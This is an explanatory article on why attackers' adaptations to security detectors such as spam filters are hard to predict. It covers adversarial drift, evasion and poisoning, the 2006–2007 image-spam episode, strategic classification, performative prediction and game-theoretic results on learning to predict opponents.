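# Why it is hard to predict how attackers will change the data in security tasks

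## What do security detectors assume about future data, and how do attackers break the assumption?

Spam filters, malware scanners and network intrusion detection systems sort incoming items into malicious and legitimate ones. Many of them use machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a rule to past examples that engineers have collected. The fitted rule is a type of classifier called a detector.

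Detectors work well as long as future data resembles past data. In security it often doesn't, because people who send spam or write malware have a reason to change what they send once a detector starts blocking it. Adversarial machine learning studies this problem, and many of its methods assume that defenders can't forecast the change. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), a chapter on one common type of classifier, calls such prediction "difficult, if not impossible".

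### What a detector learns from

To train a detector, engineers first turn each item into a list of numbers, its features. For an e-mail, one feature might be whether the word "stock" occurs and another the number of images. Each training example also has a label, malicious or legitimate. If X is the features and Y is the label, the data distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, such as how often spam messages with "stock" and one image occur, and how often legitimate messages with the same features do. Engineers don't know P(X,Y) directly and have only a sample from it.

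Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, set out the standard recipe. From a family F of candidate rules, the algorithm picks the one with the smallest total error on the training examples:

f* = argmin over f in F of Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss, the penalty for answering f(xᵢ) when the true label is yᵢ. The sum over old mail is useful mainly because it estimates the error on mail that hasn't arrived yet. This estimate relies on the stationarity assumption, which is that new mail comes from the same distribution as old mail.

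Cross-validation, the usual way to test a classifier, also assumes that future data will resemble the data already collected. The engineer splits the data into, for example, ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, repeats this until every part has served as the test, and averages the results. This catches a detector that has only memorised its examples. But the test data come from the same collection as the training data, so a spam filter's 2% error rate is an estimate only for mail of the kind already collected. If all of that mail dates from before anyone sent advertisements as pictures, the test will contain no picture advertisements, however the data are split. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, conclude that classical performance tests can't measure security.

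### What can change

The distribution of features X and labels Y can be written as P(X,Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y), where P(Y) gives the shares of malicious and legitimate items and P(X|Y) describes what the items in each class look like. A detector tries to estimate P(Y|X), the probability that an item with given features is malicious.

Suppose that half of all mail is spam, and that "stock" occurs in 10% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. The probability that a message containing the word is spam is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 91%. If the share of spam rises to 80% and nothing else changes, that probability rises to 98%. If the share stays at half but spammers drop the word until only 1% of spam contains it, the probability falls to 50% and the word no longer helps the filter distinguish spam from legitimate mail. The relation between features and labels can also change while the messages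 stay the same, for example when a user who once welcomed a share-tip newsletter starts to report it as spam.

Any such change over time is called concept drift, whatever its cause, and much of it has nothing to do with detectors. Huang, Joseph and colleagues note in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011) that ordinary data shift gradually anyway, so many detectors need periodic retraining. Spammers also change their messages with the calendar to attract readers. *The State of Spam* (2007), a monthly report from the security company Symantec, recorded gift-card spam for Father's Day soon after Mother's Day spam, and medication spam with Wimbledon in the subject line.

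Adversarial drift is the drift that attackers cause by responding to a detector. It can be very hard to distinguish from ordinary drift in a log of past mail. If a word disappears from spam, you can't tell from the log alone whether spammers stopped using it because of a filter or because the season changed.

### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes malicious items, but not the training data, so that the trained detector lets them through. A spammer who suspects that a filter penalises "cheap" writes "che4p", or pads the message with words that are common in legitimate mail. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data used to train or retrain the detector.

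In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail. Their attacker sends messages containing a huge number of different words. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, it treats thousands of ordinary words as signs of spam and starts filtering out the user's legitimate mail. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. The user may well then turn it off, which lets the spam through.

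Huang and colleagues describe a subtler attack on a detector of unusual traffic in a backbone network. The attacker adds junk traffic during the week used to train the detector, so that it later treats large surges on the targeted route as normal. When average traffic on the links increased by 10%, the detector missed 28% of later denial-of-service attacks, up from 3.67%.

Real spammers mostly use evasion, according to Huang and colleagues. Poisoning still matters when data drift, because the obvious remedy is to retrain on fresh data, and some of that data comes from the attacker. Barreno and colleagues had already warned that continuous learning relaxes the stationarity assumption but also gives an adversary the chance to influence what the system learns.

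### Image spam, 2006 and 2007

The best-known example of evasion in this literature is image spam, which began in 2006, when spam filters relied heavily on the words in a message. Spammers put the words in an attached picture instead. *Image Spam* (Schneier, 2007) reports an estimate by Doug Bowers of Symantec that image spam grew within a year from under 5% of all e-mail to up to 40%. Symantec put the peak at nearly 52% of all spam, in January 2007.

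Filter designers turned to optical character recognition (OCR), software that extracts the text from an image so that a text filter can analyze it. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) developed this approach in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, and one of the OCR plug-ins for SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, was based on their work. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* (Wang, Josephson and colleagues, 2007) describes other filters that compared a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known spam.

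Spammers defeated the fingerprints by altering each copy at random, and they defeated the OCR by distorting the lettering as in a CAPTCHA (the warped text that websites use to keep programs out).

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how well distorting the text in images evaded an OCR plug-in. They took 1,779 image-spam e-mails from their own mailboxes, replaced the pictures with ones they generated, and increased the distortion in ten steps while keeping the text readable to a person. The plug-in caught every image with clean text. At full distortion, it caught none of the images with speckled colours or lines cutting through the letters, and about 66% of those with letters placed unevenly on a patchy background.

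The spammers had beaten the new OCR module, but the filter as a whole still caught most of their messages, at least in one research group's mail. SpamAssassin adds up points from many rules, and in its strongest configuration the other rules caught 75% to 90% of the messages whose images had got past the OCR. With clean images, the plug-in could have caught most of the rest. On the real images from the same mailboxes, it raised detection only from 80.8% to 86.8%.

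Researchers then switched from reading the text in images to training classifiers to distinguish spam from photographs and charts by their visual properties. Some also treated deliberately obscured text as a sign of spam.

*Spam and the Housing Bust* (Prince, 2007) reports Symantec's estimates that image spam was already declining, from 37% of all spam in March to 16% in May and 7% in September. Spammers tried other formats, including pictures on legitimate hosting sites and, from June, PDF attachments. One kind of PDF looked like a professional stock newsletter and, as Symantec noted, had none of the usual distortion, so a detector trained to look for obscured text would have found none. PDF spam peaked at nearly 20% and had dropped below 1% by the end of August. Spam's share of all mail rose only from about 65% in June to 70% in September. In the notation above, P(Y) changed a little, while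 P(X|Y) for spam changed twice in a few months.

Biggio and colleagues, in the 2014 chapter, call the exact cause of image spam's collapse debatable. The countermeasures may have helped, but images also took longer to generate and more bandwidth to send, which limited how many a spammer could send. The Register (2007) quoted the filtering company MessageLabs as saying that a number of large businesses had taken the cruder step of blocking all e-mail with image attachments. Bowers, in Prince's article, attributed the decline to economics and said that how long an attack lasts depends on how much effort it takes to get past the filters.

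The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and they overlap, since better filters also cost spammers money. Bandwidth alone looks like a weak explanation, because images were just as large in January, when image spam peaked, and some of the PDFs contained the same kind of picture. But plain text and HTML spam partly replaced image spam, as one would expect if cost mattered.

### The 2014 claim and where it comes from

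Biggio and colleagues state the stationarity assumption, which is that the data distribution stays the same over time. They observe that an adversary may manipulate data on purpose, so the distribution can change, though only within the limits of the attacker's abilities. They add that, as in most security tasks, "predicting how the data distribution will change is difficult ...".

They cite two earlier works there instead of arguing the point. Both works share authors with the chapter, so the citations show where the idea came from but add little independent support. One is the paper by Biggio, Fumera and Roli, whose journal version dates from April 2014. Biggio and colleagues first write that an adaptive adversary makes it "difficult to predict" how many attacks a classifier will face and of which kinds. In their summary shortly afterwards, they write that this is "not possible to predict",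 but nothing in between justifies the stronger wording.

Huang and colleagues' 2011 paper builds on Berkeley work that began with Barreno and colleagues in 2006. Barreno and colleagues identified stationarity as the assumption that lets a learner rely on minimising error on past data, and asked what a malicious party could do to such a learner. Huang and colleagues went further and called violations of stationarity the "fundamental vulnerability" of learning algorithms, because an attacker with some control over either the training data or the incoming data can easily cause them. Their argument concerns how easily the distribution changes, not whether anyone could foresee the change.

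The claim is a judgement from experience, and the word "impossible" would need much more support. The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because in the next sentence Biggio and colleagues recommend that designers try to anticipate the adversary's next move. The two statements are consistent if predicting means naming the attack that will actually come, while anticipating means working out what an attacker with given goals and abilities could do.

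### Two kinds of arms race

In a reactive arms race, the attacker studies the detector and changes her items, the designer collects the new samples and retrains the detector or adds features, and the cycle repeats. For example, "Che4p" enters a spam filter's dictionary only after spam containing it has got through. In a proactive arms race, the designer tries to anticipate attacks before deploying the detector. He writes down a threat model (assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability), simulates the attacks that follow from it, and fixes the weaknesses they expose. Biggio and colleagues expect this what-if evaluation to slow the race down, because the attacker needs more time and skill to find a weakness. They concede that it leaves out whatever is unknown or changing about the attacker.

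Image spam suggests how far a designer could have foreseen such changes. Someone planning an OCR module in 2006 could have guessed that spammers would distort the letters, since CAPTCHAs relied on OCR's difficulty with distorted text. The designer would have had much more trouble guessing that spammers would move the pictures into PDF files for one summer. After that, IBM recorded two short comebacks of ordinary image spam, in autumn 2008 and April 2009, and another in December 2013.

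Attackers' changes are hard to predict partly because they depend on the detector. Spammers distorted their lettering because filters had begun to use OCR, so forecasting the spam of 2007 would have required forecasting the filters of 2007. Defenders also have to guess attackers' aims from the messages they see, and those aims can change. Threatpost reported that image spam in 2007 overwhelmingly pushed penny stocks, while image spam in 2009 advertised drugs, and only a few of the 2009 messages used random pixels.

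The records are also incomplete, even for events that everyone was watching. In July 2007, MessageLabs estimated that about 30% of spam used PDF files, while the security firm McAfee put the share at 2.6%, according to The Register. SC Magazine's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down* gave Symantec's range for that month as 2% to 8%. For image spam in 2009, IBM reported a weekly share of 13% at the April peak. Dark Reading's *MessageLabs '09 Report* gave MessageLabs' figures as an average of 28.2% for the whole year and 56.4% on a single day in April.

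## Why does deploying a detector change the attacks it will face?

Attackers adapt to the detector they face, as spammers did when they distorted their lettering to defeat OCR. Past data show how attackers responded to earlier detectors, so a forecast fitted to those data can fail when attackers adapt to a new one.

### A threshold that attackers respond to

Suppose a detector scores every item and blocks those that score t or more. Before attackers alter them, malicious items have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10. An attacker who knows t can lower an item's score, for example by rewording a message. Each point she takes off requires 1 unit of effort, and getting the item past the detector is worth 3 units of effort to her.

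The defender sets the threshold t at 6. In his past data, 40% of malicious items score 6 or more, so he expects to catch 40%. But an attacker whose item scores 8 can lower it to just under 6 at a cost of about 2, which is less than the 3 she gains by evading detection. Every attacker with an item between 6 and 9 has the same incentive and disguises it. Items above 9 would cost more to disguise than the attacker would gain, so the detector catches only those, which are 10% of malicious items.

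In the new data, the defender then finds 60% of malicious items at their natural scores below 6, 30% clustered just under 6, and 10% above 9. A threshold of 5 would apparently catch the cluster, the items above 9, and the 10% that naturally score between 5 and 6, for a total of 50%. But when he lowers the threshold to 5, attackers whose items naturally score between 5 and 8 change them to score just under 5, and he catches 20%.

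| Threshold | Catch rate the latest data imply | Catch rate after attackers respond |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 70% | 40% |

The estimate is 30 points too high every time, even though the defender uses fresh data at each step. More data wouldn't help, because the error comes from his assumption that the items will keep their scores when he moves the threshold.

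### The response map

Let θ stand for the deployed detector. In the example, θ is the threshold, while in a spam filter it might be a list of weights for thousands of words. D(θ) is the distribution of features and labels that results when the defender deploys θ. The response map is the rule that gives D(θ) for every detector the defender might deploy. The machine-learning literature usually calls it the distribution map.

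Ordinary drift doesn't depend on the detector θ. Gift-card spam arrives before Father's Day whichever filter is running, so a defender can fit the seasonal pattern and keep using it after changing the filter. With adversarial drift, the defender has samples of D(θ) only for detectors already used, so predicting D(θ) for a new one requires a further assumption about how attackers choose their changes. Real data usually contain both kinds of drift, so D(θ) may also change from month to month even if the detector stays the same.

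Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, illustrate how attacks depend on the detector with an example in which two different detectors divide the same data. Attackers trying to evade one detector move their items in a different direction from attackers trying to evade the other. The designer therefore has some control over which drifts can occur. According to the paper, most methods for handling drift treat it as independent of the detector.

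Economists call a version of this argument the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas objected to using statistical models fitted to past data to predict the effects of a new policy. People's behaviour in those data depended partly on the policies of the time, so the fitted relations could change along with the policy. For instance, even if employment used to rise with inflation, a government that raises inflation on purpose may get no extra jobs, because workers and firms come to expect the inflation and set wages accordingly. Lucas's remedy was to model whatever stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences. In the threshold example, the gain of 3 and the cost of 1 per unit stay the same.

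### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned this kind of situation into a game with two players. Jury publishes a classifier f, which answers +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant has an item x and may change it to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's best response, the action that gives a player the most given what the other player does, is

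Δ(x) = argmax over y of f(y) − c(x, y)

Contestant gains 2 when an item is accepted rather than rejected, so it changes a rejected item only if it can reach an acceptable version at a cost of less than 2. Jury wants to classify the items correctly by their original features and must choose the classifier f before Contestant moves.

For some cost functions, the defender can calculate a nearly optimal classifier. Hardt and colleagues prove this for costs of the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, where x is the original item, y is the altered version, and each term depends on only one of them. The threshold example has this form. To find the best threshold, the defender tests each candidate t on data from before the attackers respond, but counts errors as if the threshold were t + 3. To block everything with a natural score of 6 or more, he should set t = 3. For cost functions in general,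 Hardt and colleagues show that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

They also tried the method on 7,076 user reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned rough costs to changing each of 15 features, with a high cost for removing a web address, because the spam then loses its purpose, and a low cost for changing the number of words. Simulated spammers then responded using a different cost function from the one given to the algorithm. Even with this mismatch and only a small amount of evasion, the classifier beat a standard support vector machine. This is encouraging for a defender with a rough idea of the costs, but the spammers' responses came from a formula, so the experiment doesn't show whether real spammers respond this way.

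The game also assumes that Contestant knows f exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops this assumption and has Contestant estimate f from examples. The attacker's response then depends on both the detector and what the attacker has learned about it.

### Stable and optimal detectors

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) model only the response map, which describes how the data depend on the deployed model, and leave out the game behind it. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data it was meant to predict. Strategic classification is a special case. They list fraud detection among the applications, since fraudsters adapt to the system in place.

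If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of detector θ on an item z with its label, there are two things a defender could reasonably look for. An optimal detector has the lowest average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

θ_opt = argmin over θ of the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

A stable detector has the lowest average loss on the data that follow its own deployment, with those data held fixed:

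θ_st = argmin over θ of the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ_st)

If a defender deploys a stable detector, collects new data and retrains, the result is the same detector. With an optimal detector, retraining may produce a different one.

Adding legitimate mail to the threshold example shows the difference. Suppose the scores of legitimate items are spread evenly from 0 to 5, their senders don't react, and the defender wants to minimise the share of malicious items he misses plus the share of legitimate items he blocks. The optimal threshold is then 5, which blocks no legitimate items but misses 80% of malicious ones after the attackers respond.

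But 5 isn't stable, and neither is any other threshold in this example. The new data show 30% of malicious items just below 5, so retraining puts the threshold just below them, and the attackers move down again. Each round lowers the threshold and blocks more legitimate mail. At about 3.5, it misses 65% of malicious items and blocks 30% of legitimate mail, a total of 95 points. Judging by the data at that point, the defender would do better to stop trying to catch the cluster of malicious items and go back to 5, where the cycle starts again.

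### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining does settle down under conditions that involve three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how strongly the data react to the detector. If two detectors differ by a distance d, their data distributions differ by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that items have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
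- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when either the detector or an item changes.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the detector changes. A large γ means that the loss has a sharp minimum, which small changes in the data can't move far.

If two detectors differ by d, their data differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, its minimum then moves by at most (εβ/γ)d. So if εβ/γ is below 1 (that is, ε < γ/β), each round of retraining brings any two detectors closer together, and the process converges to a single stable detector. At εβ/γ = 0.5, for example, the distance to that stable detector at least halves each round.

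Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions doesn't hold. In one of their counterexamples, the loss is convex but has no curvature, and retraining moves the detector's parameter back and forth between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is.

They simulated the process with credit data on 18,357 people, in which applicants could change three of ten features to look less risky. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly. A variant that makes one small correction per round also converged when applicants reacted weakly, even though none of the reaction strengths tested met the theoretical condition that guarantees convergence.

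Retraining can converge to a bad detector. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between stable and optimal detectors, and the bound is small if ε is small compared with γ. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example, with ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, in which retraining converges to the worst available detector.

### Do attackers meet the conditions?

The defender has some control over whether the loss meets the conditions. In the threshold example, the attackers' response is rather mild. If the threshold falls by 0.1, the heap of 30% moves down by 0.1, and about 1% of items, which are no longer worth disguising, go back up by about 3. The average movement is 0.06, so ε is about 0.6. Retraining still cycles because the loss counts errors, so it jumps whenever the threshold passes the heap. Logistic regression, a common method for fitting detectors, has a smooth loss, and a penalty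 on large weights makes it strongly convex.

A heavier penalty increases γ, which can guarantee convergence, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that it can also remove the meaningful solutions. A heavy enough penalty pushes all the weights towards zero, producing a detector that is stable but barely distinguishes spam from legitimate mail.

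The condition on ε is harder to meet because attackers often gain nothing unless they get past the detector. In the credit simulation, each applicant gains a little from every small reduction in the predicted risk, so everyone's features shift smoothly with the detector. A spammer gains nothing until the message passes. In the threshold example, ε is still small because the natural scores are spread evenly, so a small change in the threshold affects only a few attackers' decisions. But spam comes in campaigns of near-identical messages. Suppose a single campaign makes up 30% of malicious items, with a natural score of 8.9. At t = 6, its sender lowers the score by 2.9 and gets through. At t = 5.8, she would have to lower it by 3.1, so she gives up. Even a tiny change in the threshold across t = 5.9 switches the whole 30%, and no finite ε can describe that.

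The theory also assumes that the response map is fixed, so the same detector always leads to the same data. But attackers learn and keep their tools. A spammer who writes a program to produce PDF files in response to a filter can keep using it after the filter is gone. Some later work lets the data depend on the whole history of deployed detectors, which accounts for these tools but requires the defender to estimate much more.

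Knowing how large ε is for real attackers would help, but neither the review-spam experiment nor the credit simulation measures it, because both compute the responses from a formula. Image spam's move into PDF files in the summer of 2007 looks more like a jump than a smooth shift, but one episode isn't enough to estimate a response map.

### Results from 2026

Anagnostides and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could find a stable detector when simple retraining fails. They show that once εβ/γ rises slightly above 1, the problem is PPAD-complete, which means that in the worst case it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in a general game. Computer scientists doubt that an efficient algorithm exists for either problem. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift in proportion to the detector.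 Because it concerns only the hardest cases, a stable version of a particular spam filter might still be easy to find.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around the problem with randomisation, without any condition on the response map. The defender uses a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss ends up close to that of the best single detector on the same data. If the loss is strongly convex, retraining on all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest batch, is one such algorithm. After many rounds, the defender keeps all the detectors he has trained and picks one at random for each deployment. This mixture is nearly stable, since no single detector would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

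This theorem is strong, but it guarantees a defender less than it seems to. It compares detectors on data that have already arrived, the same comparison that misled the defender in the threshold example. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) uses a more demanding measure, Stackelberg regret, which accounts for how attackers would have responded to a different detector. On the data from t = 6, the ordinary comparison gives t = 5 a catch rate of 50%, while the Stackelberg comparison gives it 20%.

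The theorem also assumes that people respond to the specific detector the defender has drawn. If a spam filter draws a new detector for every message, spammers can respond only to the mixture's average behavior, and the guarantee no longer clearly applies.

### Calculating the response in advance

The instability of retraining is a separate matter from predictability. In the threshold example, retraining never settles down, yet anyone who knows the response map can calculate every number in advance. Attackers disguise all items that score between t and t + 3, so for thresholds up to 7 the detector catches a share of

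(10 − (t + 3)) / 10 = (7 − t) / 10

At t = 5 this is 20%, and the defender can calculate it before he deploys anything. Attackers' response to the detector doesn't by itself prevent prediction. The prediction fails when the defender leaves that response out of the calculation or gets it wrong.

The defender could even have used the data that misled him to learn how attackers would respond. At t = 6, no malicious item scores between 6 and 9. This three-unit gap shows that attackers will make up to three units of change, so he could have predicted the 20% correctly. Real data would rarely show such a clean gap, since attackers differ in their gains and costs and the defender knows neither exactly.

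*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), concludes that a defender who knows how the data respond to each detector well enough to simulate it can get close to an optimal detector without deploying one, because he can simulate as many rounds of retraining as he likes. Without that knowledge, finding the optimal detector is usually much harder than finding a stable one, because he has to explore how the data respond to every detector he might use.

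Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, built such a simulation for text. It trains a detector against an imaginary spammer who rewrites each message to get past it. Earlier models of this kind let the spammer write anything, so the best way past the detector could be a string of meaningless letters, which no real spammer would bother to send. Benfield and colleagues therefore require the new message to stay similar to the original, as measured by a language model that turns text into numbers. In their example, "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it" became "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it", which got past the detector with a similarity of 0.992. The nonsense string scored only 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 would rule it out.

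On average, detectors trained this way performed better than those from the unrestricted model. But the right minimum depends on how much real spammers are willing to change their messages. To measure that, a defender would need each spam message and its previous version, and Benfield and colleagues point out that he is unlikely to have the previous versions.

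## Could a perfectly rational defender learn to predict an attacker?

Even a defender who reasons perfectly may not be able to learn how attackers will respond to a new detector, however long the defender watches them. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, studied an idealised case in which two perfectly rational players play the same game against each other forever. They proved that in some very simple games, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning methods they use.

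### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same time. If the pennies match, B gives A a dollar, and if they don't, A gives B a dollar. If B chose heads 60% of the time, A could play heads every time and win 60% of the rounds, so B would do better to change. The game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is for both to choose heads and tails with equal probability.

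A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, rather than choosing one action for certain as in a pure strategy. If B plays heads and tails with equal probability, A can't predict her next choice, but he can know the probabilities exactly. Foster and Young therefore count a forecast as good if its probabilities are close to the ones the opponent is using, even if the player can't predict the next move.

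A defender and a spammer play a similar game if the defender's filter has time to examine either the text or the images in each day's mail, but not both. The defender wants to examine whichever the spammer uses that day, and the spammer wants to use whichever the filter doesn't examine.

### How a prediction defeats itself

With dollar prizes, each player knows what the other wants, so Foster and Young replace the dollars with snacks. If both pennies show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, she buys him a milk shake. If A plays heads and B plays tails, he buys her a Coke, and if A plays tails and B plays heads, he buys her a bag of chips. Each player knows his or her own tastes but not the other's. They play once a day, their tastes never change, and for the moment they care only about that day's snack.

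Suppose B has alternated for ten days and played heads on the tenth. A predicts tails and, because he wants to match, plays tails. But if B is also a good predictor, she foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong because he acted on it.

This problem arises whenever both players choose a definite action. Whatever the two actions are, one player loses, and she would have chosen differently if she had correctly predicted the other's action. So both can predict well only if at least one of them randomizes her choice.

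A perfectly rational player mixes only when both actions are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose that the first ten days lead B to expect heads from A with probability 0.127. She then mixes only if

0.127 · u(buy cone) + 0.873 · u(eat chips) = 0.127 · u(drink Coke) + 0.873 · u(buy shake)

Here u is the value she puts on each outcome. The left side is the value she expects from playing heads, and the right side is the value she expects from playing tails. The two sides are equal only if the difference in value between drinking a Coke and buying a cone is exactly 0.873/0.127, or about 6.87, times the difference between eating chips and buying a shake. If the first difference is even slightly larger than that, she plays tails for certain.

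Foster and Young assume that each of B's values is drawn at random from an interval, once, before play begins. The probability that such values satisfy a given equation exactly is zero. Ten days of play can go in only about a million ways, so B has finitely many possible forecasts and finitely many equations to satisfy, and the probability that any of them holds is still zero. The same argument applies to A and to every later day, so neither player ever mixes, and on any given day at least one of them is predicting badly. Foster and Young acknowledge that James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 to show that players who care only about the current round can't learn a mixed equilibrium.

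### What the theorem proves

The full theorem covers players who also care about the future. Let pₜ be a player's forecast for round t, and let qₜ be the probabilities with which the opponent actually chooses in that round. The player learns to predict if the mean-square error goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows:

(1/T) · Σₜ |pₜ − qₜ|² → 0

This must happen with probability one. The test is lenient, because a player who forecasts badly only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on still passes, but being off by 0.5 in every hundredth round is enough to fail.

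Foster and Young start from a two-player game, such as matching pennies, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players randomise over all their actions in every equilibrium. They add a small random amount to each payoff, and only the player who receives that payoff knows the amount. Both players optimise exactly given their forecasts, value the future less than the present, and base their forecasts only on the actions they have observed. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

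Players who plan ahead are harder to analyse because they might settle into a predictable pattern without mixing. To rule this out, Foster and Young suppose that both players do learn to predict, and derive a contradiction:

- If both learn, there must be long stretches in which both forecast accurately.
- In such a stretch, neither can expect to win much. Their gains add up to about zero, and each can get about zero by tossing a coin.
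- If one player leaned heavily towards one action, the other would foresee it and win more than that. So both must be mixing in every round of the stretch.
- Each must then be indifferent between playing heads throughout the stretch and playing tails throughout, which again has probability zero.

An earlier working paper by Foster and Young contains the same theorem, but its abstract makes the stronger claim that someone predicts badly in almost every period. The published abstract claims only that this happens "a positive fraction of the time", which is what the theorem supports. The theorem implies that errors above some fixed size never become vanishingly rare, but it doesn't specify how common they are.

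The theorem also leaves open which player fails to predict the other. Suppose a spammer always expects the defender to repeat yesterday's check, so she sends whatever he didn't check yesterday. She counts as perfectly rational, because in this theory a rational player only has to act optimally on her beliefs, however poor they are. A defender who has guessed her rule can predict every move and win every day. This is consistent with the theorem, since the spammer never learns to predict him. So in games of this kind, a perfectly rational defender could learn to predict an attacker, but only if she isn't also learning to predict him.

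### Beliefs with a grain of truth

An earlier result looks much more hopeful. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule eventually predict each other accurately if their starting beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This means that each player initially gives the opponent's actual strategy some positive probability, however small.

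For example, suppose a defender is 99% sure that a spammer chooses between text and images each day by tossing a coin, and gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that she alternates, starting with text. If she alternates, he will be about 91% sure of it after ten days, because a coin would produce that sequence only once in 1,024 tries. After twenty days he will be 99.99% sure.

The main difficulty is making sure the defender's list of possible attacker strategies includes the one the attacker actually uses. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that in many repeated games, players who hold suitably diverse beliefs about each other, and respond optimally to those beliefs, each choose a strategy that the other was certain wouldn't occur.

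Nachbar illustrates the conflict with matching pennies. In the spam version, each player believes the other always chooses text, always chooses images, or tosses a coin, and gives each possibility some probability. One optimal plan for the defender is to see what the spammer sends on the first day and check for that from then on. One optimal plan for the spammer is to see what the defender checks for on the first day and send the other type from then on. Neither plan is among the three possibilities the opponent considers, because both plans depend on what the opponent does.

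Suppose both choose text on the first day. From the second day on, the defender checks text and the spammer sends images. The spammer becomes ever more confident that the defender always checks text, and her forecasts are right. The defender has seen text once and images ever since, which rules out both "always text" and "always images", so he concludes that she is tossing a coin. He keeps forecasting a 50% chance of images even though she now sends only images. Because he believes both checks are equally likely to succeed, he has no reason to switch to checking images.

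Adding these plans to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the best response to the longer list is even more complicated and again falls outside it. The defender also can't prepare for every possible strategy. Whatever forecasting rule he uses, the spammer could send images whenever the rule gives them a probability of 50% or less, and text otherwise. The rule would then be off by at least 50 percentage points every day. Nachbar concludes that players can't avoid some naivety about their opponents. He claims only that caution and rationality aren't enough to rule out a failure to learn, not that failure is certain or even likely.

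### Regular on average

Foster and Young point out that players who can't predict each other may still look regular to an outside observer. Their example is fictitious play, a simple learning rule in which each player assumes that the opponent will choose each action as often as in the past, and plays the best response. In matching pennies, each player's overall frequencies of heads and tails approach the equal odds of the equilibrium, although neither player is choosing at random.

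In the spam game, suppose both players start with a slight expectation that the other will choose text. The spammer then sends images for 3 days, text for 7, images for 11 and text for 15, and the runs keep getting longer. After 5,050 days, she has sent text on 51% of them. The defender looks only at the totals, so his forecasts approach 50%, as they would if she were tossing a coin, even though each of her moves is certain. An observer who noticed the runs could predict nearly every move by expecting her to repeat the previous day's choice.

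A forecast can also be right for a group of opponents and wrong for every member. Suppose that 100 spammers have behaved identically so far but have different payoffs, and that tomorrow 60 of them will certainly send images and 40 will certainly send text. A forecast of 60% images is correct for the group, but it is off by 40 points for each spammer who sends images and by 60 points for each who sends text. Foster and Young show that even players who draw all the right conclusions about payoffs from past play have this problem with almost every individual opponent. The group forecast may still be enough for a defender who only has to decide how much capacity to give to image analysis.

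### Players who optimise only approximately

*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, a later paper by Foster and Young, gets a better result by no longer requiring players to optimise exactly. Young describes the method in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (2016). Each player guesses at random how often the opponent chooses each action, and usually, but not always, plays the best action against that guess. Occasionally, the player compares the guess with the opponent's actual choices over a long series of rounds. If the two are close, the player keeps the guess, and otherwise picks a new one at random.

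*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003) shows that, with long enough tests and a strict enough standard, the players are close to a Nash equilibrium in nearly all rounds, even if they know nothing about each other's payoffs beforehand. Approximate optimisation helps because players can mix between options without valuing them exactly equally. A player who slightly prefers heads can choose it slightly more often. *Learning with Hazy Beliefs* reaches a similar result for rational players by adding a small random component to their beliefs.

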